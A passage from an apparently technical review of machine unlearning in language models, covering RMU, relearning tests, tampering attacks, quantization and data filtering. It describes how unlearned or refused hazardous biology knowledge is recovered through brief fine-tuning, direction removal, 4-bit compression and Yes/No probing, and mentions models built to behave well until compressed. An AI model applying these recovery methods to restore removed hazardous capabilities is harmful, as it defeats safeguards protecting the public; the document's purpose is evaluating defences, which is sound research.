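Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for a token at a chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's vector for the same token. The number *c* sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a toy model has two-entry activations, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target *cu* is (6, 8). Before training, a question about one virus gives (3, 1) and a question about another gives (1, 2). After training, both give roughly (6, 8), so later layers have no usable information about which virus the question was about. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes this as collapsing the activations for the whole forget set to a single point. A cookery question that gave (2, 2) before training should still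 give (2, 2).

Older methods work on the model's answers. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, lowering the probability of the right answer, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is the model's usual prediction error. The first term has no natural stopping point, so the right answer can become less likely than a wrong one. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that after one such method, answers read from the model's later layers were right only about 20% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A model that had forgotten the information would do no better or worse than guessing, but if each question has two options, reversing these answers would make about 80% of them right, so the information is still there.

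RMU's early results looked very good. The first version, CUT, pushed activations in an "expert"-to-"novice" direction instead of towards a random vector. It cut Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only 1.5 points. But it also greatly reduced the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which the developers had wanted to keep. Linear probes trained on the edited models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500. Li, Pan and colleagues took this as a sign that the unlearning was resilient, though they ran the search on just one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

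The probes and the prompt search could not show what was left in the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as behaving like a switch that turns the model's activations into noise for every token after a hazardous concept appears in the prompt. A probe on those activations will find very little, even if the knowledge is intact and would reappear if someone disabled the switch. According to Proud and Fram, Łucki and colleagues restored benchmark accuracy after RMU by removing a single direction, and also by fine-tuning on unrelated data.

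### A test that separates hiding from removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact should end up with weights that are not predictably different. Formally, if $\theta$ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning method and *Y* is the true answer, then *U* has removed the fact when

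$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. When it is zero, studying the weights doesn't help anyone guess the year.

Nobody can calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, but it can undo a general suppression of such answers. If accuracy on the test questions rises, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

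The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If these accuracies are 60% and 66%, the recovery rate is 91%. The rate would stay above zero even after complete removal, because a model that doesn't know the facts still guesses some answers correctly.

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, whether the test covered the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning more aggressively didn't help much. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model scored only 25% on what it was supposed to keep, retraining recovered most of the event years.

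The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then used unlearning to remove them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Real removal should give about the same result, because a model that had never seen these facts reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to erase. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them overstate how durable unlearning would be for pretrained knowledge of biology. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind, though.

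They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the weights. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

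The test is much better at exposing hidden knowledge than at proving removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, which makes it hard to apply to a skill such as programming. Roger points out, in a discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post summarising the work, that a model that resisted fine-tuning could pass the test with all its knowledge intact. Combining unlearning with a tamper-resistant defence therefore makes the test's result harder to interpret.

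One reader of the post objected that the test may be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were removed, the model's remaining knowledge might constrain the missing facts so closely that a little related training would let it reconstruct them. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily restore the facts, a developer should not be confident that an attacker couldn't do the same. This seems right for safety, where it matters little whether the attacker has uncovered a fact or reconstructed it.

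### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology with eight different methods, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one published TAR model, for 65 models in all. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt search and six tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the best version from each of six methods, along with the quality of its ordinary conversation before any attack, scored from 0 to 1.

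| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering can restore a capability that representation rerouting seems to have removed when the model is tested only with prompts. Che and colleagues gave the method 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the model can only guess on the removed subject and has lost nothing elsewhere, but tampering restored 40 points of the model's biology score.

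None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Some of the fine-tuning data came from biology papers, so this test is less clean than Deeb and Roger's, but one step can hardly teach a model expert virology. Only TAR withstood these attacks, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, and Qi and colleagues' repeated attacks, described earlier, broke it.

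A developer who never releases a model's weights could also fine-tune it privately to get a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered jailbreak might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. This was still true of 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute tried prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen. All 65 models came from the same original, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

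Work from 2026 mostly agrees that further training can restore a removed capability. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained Gemma-2-2B on paragraphs about 18 removed concepts. The paragraphs left out direct answers to the test questions, but accuracy still recovered after both RMU and the newer method CRISP. Combining these methods with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect, changed the result by only about one point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

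The wording of the questions also affects how much removed knowledge a test recovers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. An example would be asking which river runs through a country's capital instead of asking for the capital. With RMU and four other methods, the multi-hop questions recovered more of the removed knowledge than the direct ones on most of the models. A developer who tests with only direct questions will probably overestimate how much is gone.

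### Removing geography and Perl

Proud and Fram asked whether any current method could remove a capability, withstand attack and leave related skills intact. They used harmless subjects, as in their film-director tests, and public models with up to 8 billion parameters.

In one experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong place name if someone stripped the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as the capital of Canada. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest answers, and asked the defended model about each one: "Is Toronto the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No." They picked the candidate with the highest value of

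$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

Without any training, this method picked the true answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2% for an undefended model.

The 90.8% figure is little evidence about unlearning, since these models had learned to refuse and mislead, not to forget. It also overstates how useful the attack was, because it excludes questions where the small model never suggested the right answer. Over all 159 questions, the method was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for simply taking the small model's majority answer.

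Proud and Fram's RMU experiment is better evidence about unlearning. They tried 24 versions of RMU on geography facts in two Qwen3 models. In the eight versions that edited the deepest layer, the true answer ranked first as a continuation of a sentence only 47% to 60% of the time, but it ranked first for every fact when they ranked the same candidates by the probability of "Yes". All 24 versions also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had decided to allow.

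Programming skill broke down more abruptly. Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to write Perl programs, then ran the programs it wrote for 33 problems, with four attempts at each. The share that worked declined slowly from 93.9%, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373. This was one run, and RMU did not always cause such a quick collapse. RepNoise caused a sharp drop in a single step in all eight runs.

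Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training at the right moment, and the model's prediction error gives little warning of it. When the probability of correct Perl had fallen by about the same amount, models trained with RepNoise wrote 76% to 93% fewer working programs, while those trained with NPO, which lowers the probability of target answers relative to the original model, wrote 8% to 15% fewer. In a pilot, models with edits to several spread-out layers or to every layer went straight to giving cut-off or empty answers, which looks more like general damage than a loss of Perl.

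Editing only layer 6 removed Perl more selectively than wider edits did. In all five runs, Proud and Fram found a point where the model's success rate in Perl had fallen by more than half, while its rates in Python and Bash had each fallen by less than 10 percentage points. Wider edits reached such a point in at most two of five runs. But after fine-tuning on eight examples, all five models edited only at layer 6 recovered at least half of what they had lost. For instance, a model whose success rate in Perl had fallen from 94% to 40% would have returned to at least 67%.

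The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the stopping points afterwards from saved copies, and the wider edits differed in strength and position as well as in the number of layers. When they tried to stop the all-layer edit during training, three of five new runs damaged Bash before reaching the target for Perl. After they added Bash to the retain set, all five further runs still damaged Bash first. Rounding the weights for release can also erase gentle edits, as the next section explains.

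### Finding the knowledge first

If Perl and Bash share layers, a developer might do better by finding the weights or features that matter only for Perl. Proud and Fram tested four versions of this approach on factual knowledge, and none clearly beat an edit made without searching for such weights or features.

Two of the methods split weight matrices into simpler components and delete the ones that seem to hold a fact. In a 67-million-parameter model, weak deletions left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or ordinary text. Sometimes the method picked the same components for different facts. On film-director facts in Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the chosen components was more selective than deleting random ones, but accuracy on the targeted facts fell only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before other film facts were damaged. RMU, which involves no search, lowered accuracy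 by about 70 points, though nobody checked its side effects at that strength.

Proud and Fram did not try to recover the deleted film facts, because their attack had restored less than half of what RMU, an ordinary edit, had removed. If the attack had also failed to recover the film facts, that failure would have given no useful information about the new edit.

A third method, PISCES, edits weights according to the features they write, where a feature is a pattern of activation that seems to represent a concept. Proud and Fram used it to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning restored most of the comparable RMU models but not the PISCES ones. However, several models also resisted recovery after the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, so this resistance may not be evidence that PISCES removed the targeted knowledge.

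A random control like this separates the effect of the edit's location from the effect of editing at all. Suppose an edit to the Harry Potter features and an edit to random features both lower accuracy to 30%. If fine-tuning brings the first model back to 40% and the second to 80%, the location probably matters. If both stop at 40%, editing may make models harder to retrain regardless of location. The comparison is fair only if the random edit removes about as much of the target knowledge and does about as much other damage. Proud and Fram consider their result inconclusive, not evidence that PISCES fails, because their random edits removed less of the target knowledge and the other damage didn't fully match. The PISCES models could still learn five of eight invented facts, compared with six of eight for the original model, so the edit had not stopped them learning altogether.

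In the fourth experiment, Proud and Fram used a small model in which many names have their own token. They reset the input vectors for 140 of these tokens, and recall of the related facts fell to 6%. Copying in adjusted vectors from another model raised it to 82%. The same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model whose training data had excluded those names, so the new vectors must have brought many of the facts with them. The recovery alone therefore doesn't show that the deeper layers had kept the facts. The experiment also has limited reach, because few names in larger models have their own token.

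Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Their experiments covered only small models and harmless subjects, so the results don't rule out a better method. But a developer who relies on unlearning has to show that no affordable attack recovers the capability, and an attack with eight examples is very cheap.

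### Distilling into a fresh model

The best positive result comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025). Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned a capability would remove that capability durably. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, and trained a randomly initialised model to do the same. Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean. The originally bilingual model relearned it quickly, while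 the randomly initialised one was about as slow as the oracle. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

A test of outputs alone therefore can't establish removal, however thorough it is. Deeb and Roger had pointed out a problem with measuring relearning time as well: there is usually no way to say how many steps would be enough to show that the knowledge is gone. This experiment avoids that problem by using the oracle, which never learned any Korean, as the comparison.

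Real developers have no oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a student with random weights. The students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher has to suppress the capability well, though. In the arithmetic test, distillation after RMU helped less, probably because the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

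Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the group also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call this method UNDO, and the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. Distillation then repairs the copy until it performs nearly as well as the teacher on what it should keep. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

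The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. After UNDO, Gemma-2-2B relearned the WMDP material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining used. That is plausible, but virology may also be harder to separate from the rest of biology than Korean is from English.

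In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee is more pessimistic about unlearning than the paper he discusses. He argues that the same weights support many behaviours, so truly removing a capability means rebuilding much of the network, and the compute required should grow with how much has to change. On this view, a robust method that needs little compute may not exist. Lee also warns that damaging the weights is necessary for removal but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer still has to attack the repaired model to see whether the capability returns.

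*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers some support from a much simpler setting. A network learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned on a version with some rules deleted. For a long time during fine-tuning, it could still relearn most kinds of deleted rule much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. That advantage disappeared after enough further fine-tuning. Ordinary training can apparently erase old knowledge, but only long after the model has stopped showing it.

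Distillation is most attractive to a company that already planned to distil its model, since unlearning beforehand adds little to the cost. Otherwise, the developer would have to pay for much of the model's training again. Proud and Fram plan to test a related idea, which is to reset part of a model's activations and then restore its harmless abilities from a teacher trained on filtered data.

Even complete removal would apply only to what is in the weights. Roger notes in his post that a model can still learn the missing information from a document in its prompt or work it out by reasoning, and he expects this to become more of a problem as models improve.

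## What happens to an edit when the weights are rounded?

Rounding can remove an edit even when no one intends to. Developers usually train a model in a precise number format and release it in a less precise one, and users often compress it further. Each conversion rounds every weight to a value that the new format can store. If an edit changed a weight only slightly, rounding can undo the change.

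### What each format can store

During training, developers usually keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, so that many tiny changes can add up. They mostly release models in bf16, a 16-bit format that takes half the memory but has only 8 significant binary digits. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Each weight in a 4-bit copy takes one of sixteen values, and the file is about a quarter the size of the bf16 file.

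Between 1/128 and 1/64 (about 0.0078 and 0.0156), bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.000061 apart. It stores a weight of 0.0123 as the nearest of these, 0.012329. If fine-tuning adds 0.00001 to this stored value, the result rounds back to 0.012329 on export and the change is lost. An addition of 0.0001 survives because the result rounds to 0.012451, which makes the stored change slightly larger, about 0.00012.

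The gap between neighbouring values doubles each time a weight's size passes a power of two. For a weight $w_0$ that is already a bf16 value, rounding erases any change $\Delta w$ away from zero for which

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}$$

This limit is half the gap, or 0.0000305 for a weight near 0.0123. It is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

A single training step often changes a weight by less than that. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), more than 99.4% of a small Qwen model's bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, while the changes kept building up in the fp32 master copy. Some training code has no master copy. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, fine-tuned robot-control models this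 way and found that rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check. The training error still fell, which hid the problem. At a tenth of the default learning rate (which sets the size of each update), one model succeeded in 4.3% of its test attempts when trained without a master copy and 49.3% when trained with one.

### Gentle attacks and gentle unlearning

Proud and Fram measured how much of a relearning attack survives the conversion. They started from a Qwen3-8B model that had lost some of its Perl skill through RMU, and fine-tuned copies to bring it back. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples, with three runs of each, and tested the programs that the models wrote for 75 problems. The share of the attacker's gain lost in conversion is

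$$1 - \frac{A_{16} - R_{16}}{A_{32} - R_{32}}$$

where *R* is the share of programs that worked before the attack, *A* is the share afterwards, and the subscripts give the number of bits. If an attack raises the success rate from 40% to 60% in fp32 but only from 40% to 45% in bf16, it has lost 75% of its gain.

The gentlest attack, with eight examples and the lowest learning rate, lost 82% of its gain, though the 95% interval is wide, from 51% to 107%. A loss above 100% would mean that the attacked model did worse in bf16 than before the attack. Attacks with at least ten times that learning rate kept nearly all of their gain, among the 13 combinations that recovered enough skill to measure. Proud and Fram changed the arithmetic used to run the model as well as the stored weights, so rounding the stored weights may not account for the whole 82%.

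Rounding is therefore no defence against relearning. An attacker can raise the learning rate, or simply keep the attacked weights in fp32.

Rounding may be a bigger problem for a developer who unlearns gently to protect a model's other abilities. In early runs with two other unlearning methods, Proud and Fram found that the drop in the log probability of correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copies than in the fp32 models they came from. A follow-up across four methods was inconclusive, partly because one of the edits had barely worked even in fp32. Still, a developer who tests only the fp32 model could release a bf16 copy that keeps more of the skill than the test suggested.

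The number of weight changes that rounding erases is not enough to predict how much a model's behaviour will change. Proud and Fram also took eight LoRA fine-tunes that removed refusals from a small Qwen model and merged each into bf16 weights. Merging erased 37% to 41% of the individual weight changes, but no model's count of compliant answers, out of 200, moved by more than eight. The erased changes were probably too small to matter much. For example, if 40 weights change by 1 unit and 60 change by 10, the 40 small changes make up less than 1% of the total squared change.

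### When each weight has only three values

Rounding can do much more damage to ternary models, in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned ternary models from three laboratories on school mathematics. During training, each weight has a hidden number in a finer format and is nonzero only if that number is far enough from zero. The laboratories' documented export steps first round the hidden numbers to bf16.

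Suppose a hidden number starts 0.3 of a bf16 step below the threshold. Training raises it by 0.4 of a step, which switches the weight from 0 to +1. Rounding then returns the hidden number to its starting value, so the exported weight is 0 again.

With a very low learning rate, this rounding reversed 96.3% of the weight changes from zero to nonzero in Falcon-E-1B-Base and 95.3% of all weight changes in BitCPM-CANN-0.5B. When answers had to be in the format Falcon-E had learned, its accuracy fell from 58.79% to 0.78% on export. Much of that drop seems to come from lost formatting, because accuracy fell only to 47.07% when Sahai and colleagues accepted the last number in each answer.

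They had chosen the low learning rate to study the effect, not because developers normally use it. At Falcon-E's documented rate, which is 160 times higher, rounding reversed only 0.6% of the switches and made no detectable difference to accuracy. (Accuracy was only about 16% at that rate even before export.)

Sahai and colleagues also tested two remedies. One directly saves the −1, 0 and +1 values from training, and the other adjusts the hidden numbers so that the usual export tools produce those values. With either remedy, all three models met the researchers' criterion of losing no more than 4 points of accuracy. Both remedies rely on the ternary format's ability to store the trained values exactly, so neither is available for an ordinary model rounded to 4 bits.

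### Compression can bring back unlearned text

Compressing a model to 8 or 4 bits is called quantization. In a simple version, the step between neighbouring values depends on the largest weight in a block:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here *N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.0125 at 8 bits. If unlearning raises that weight to 0.0133, the 8-bit value moves to 0.013125, but the 4-bit value stays at 0.01.

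A weight near a rounding boundary can still change. Raising 0.0145 by the same 0.001 changes its 4-bit value from 0.01 to 0.02. If the weights are spread evenly, about one in ten will cross a boundary this way and change by a full step of 0.01, ten times the size of the edit. Rounding cancels the edit in the other weights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model learns a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then unlearns them. After unlearning with methods designed to also preserve other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

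One model scored 99.8 for reproducing the novels before unlearning, 13.0 after it, and 75.6 after 4-bit compression. Compression also raised its score on knowledge it was meant to keep from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 after the same compression. The compression seems to have reversed both the intended effect of the edit and the harm it had done. Anyone who downloads such a model could do this by accident, without training it or knowing what the developer had removed.

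Later results are more mixed. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested NPO on the novels and on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. After 4-bit compression, the score for knowledge of the novels rose from 2.10 to 30.30, but accuracy on WMDP stayed at 28%. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes a different unlearning method, also reports no consistent recovery on WMDP. The difference could come from the kind of knowledge or from how far each method moved the weights, and these experiments don't separate the two.

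Hazardous knowledge that stays hidden after compression may still be in the model. Fan and colleagues found that compression barely changed WMDP accuracy after RMU, but the fine-tuning attacks described in the last section restored much of what RMU had removed.

Recovery doesn't always happen on MUSE either. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used the same combination of methods that gave the jump from 13.0 to 75.6, but its model scored 0 for reproducing the novels both before and after 4-bit compression. Whether an edit survives seems to depend on the training settings as much as on the method.

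### Attempts to make unlearning survive compression

Changing the weights more can help an edit survive rounding, but it can also damage abilities the model should keep. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate, and they limited the edit to the parts of the model that seemed most involved in the unwanted text. With the method above, this lowered the compressed model's score for reproducing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered its score on knowledge it should have kept from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, a score for truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression.

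Abitante and colleagues used LoRA to make larger changes with less damage, then merged the changes into the weights before rounding. This mainly helped the model keep its other knowledge. On the novels, one method scored 58.1 for retained knowledge at 4 bits with LoRA and 50.2 without it. The improvement in forgetting varied with the method and the text.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) instead concentrates larger changes in selected layers, and reports that more of the changes are at least half a 4-bit step. This only roughly indicates which changes survive rounding, since a change of exactly half a step crosses a rounding boundary about half the time. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measures the compressed model itself. After 4-bit compression, the model's score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a compressed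 model that had never learned the articles.

A developer can also simulate the rounding during unlearning, as Khan and Sohel did in *DurableUn* (2026). After 4-bit rounding, their model correctly answered only 4.4% of the questions it was meant to forget. But the forgetting was hardly selective, since the model also correctly answered only 4.5% of the questions it was meant to retain, compared with about 50% for ordinary methods.

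The problem the paper addresses, unlearned answers returning after rounding, also depended on how the rounding was done. The answers returned when a LoRA correction was rounded separately from the main weights, but not when it was merged into the model and everything was compressed to a common 4-bit format. The 8-bit results are hard to trust because the score on forgotten questions was zero even for methods that had scored about 0.6 before rounding.

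### Testing the version that will run

Compression can also change how often a model refuses, even if nobody has edited it. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. When the reply began with a few compliant words, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original (34.8% compared with 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it isn't clearly safer. The third model showed no significant change.

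To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise. The average effect across the six altered versions of each model was close to zero, so the direction of the change depended on the particular rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither model. A general quality check could easily miss the problem, because adding only half the rounding error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often but hardly changed the probability it gave to ordinary text.

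A safety test of the bf16 release therefore doesn't cover the 4-bit copies that people make from it. Kaya notes that an attacker can even create this gap deliberately, by building a model that behaves well until someone compresses it.

Comparisons of weights need the same care. Sahai and colleagues examined seven ternary models whose laboratories had also published the numbers from which the ternary weights were calculated. When they repeated the calculation in fp32, 0.83% to 1.77% of the weights differed from the released ones, even though no one had tampered with them.

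An auditor who finds that most weights are identical to the original can't conclude that someone deliberately edited only the ones that differ, because rounding may have erased small changes to the rest. In 40 fine-tuned robot-control models that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, Singh found that a median of 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the original, although the training had been free to change all of them. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that 36% to 92% of language models' bf16 weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

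## Does keeping knowledge out during pretraining last longer?

Fine-tuning a model, or even rounding its weights, can bring back unlearned knowledge because the model still contains it. Developers can avoid this problem by removing hazardous documents from the training data before pretraining, which is called data filtering. For factual knowledge, filtering has withstood fine-tuning far better than unlearning has. It does less to control broad skills such as hacking, or habits such as refusal.

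The difference arises because an attacker has to supply more of the knowledge when the model never learned it. Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 unrelated facts, and an attacker has training examples for 100 of them. Training on those 100 can bring back most of the other 900 in a model that learned all 1,000 and now suppresses them, as it did in Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning. The same training can teach only the 100 to a model that was never trained on any of the facts. Real facts are more closely related than these, so a model trained on ordinary biology might infer some of what is missing.

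### How a filter works

In the main test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some models on all the text and others on a version without material related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. A language model first drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Training documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 92% of the total, are kept without further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. A news story that mentions pathogens a few times would go to the classifier and probably be kept. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model.

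In practice, the group relied heavily on the first stage, the keyword filter. Both filtering schemes used only keywords for the main phase of training and discarded 8.4% of its documents. The schemes differed only in a shorter final phase, which uses more specialised text. There, the strong filter again used only keywords and discarded 9.4% of documents, while the weak filter added the classifier and discarded 5.0%. So the models' ignorance comes mostly from keyword filtering, which also removed plenty of harmless text.

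O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and another in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is the post-training method called representation rerouting earlier, and it scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

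### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards.

Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles gave more direct evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of virology. Such articles can disrupt a mechanism that suppresses this knowledge, but they teach almost no virology.

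One attack, which altered the filtered models' activations directly, worked surprisingly well. It raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without visible answer options. The group suspects that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The group also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with wrong facts, then mixed these into the final phase of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' biology scores. The group suggests that text about biology, even false text, may have helped the models exploit the test.

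A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could often read it without a model's help. This point is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can search for and combine dozens of papers.

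### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

Filters miss some documents, and a model can also pick up parts of a subject from text that looks harmless. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore use some of the discarded documents as negative examples during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting these documents. In simplified form, the step is

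$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_F)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is its prediction error on the discarded documents $D_F$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. This update is the gradient ascent described earlier. Applying it to a finished model often damages the model's general abilities, but during pretraining the next 50 ordinary steps can repair much of the damage.

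Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The last three columns show how much each method raised error on test questions before fine-tuning, compared with no filtering.

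| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
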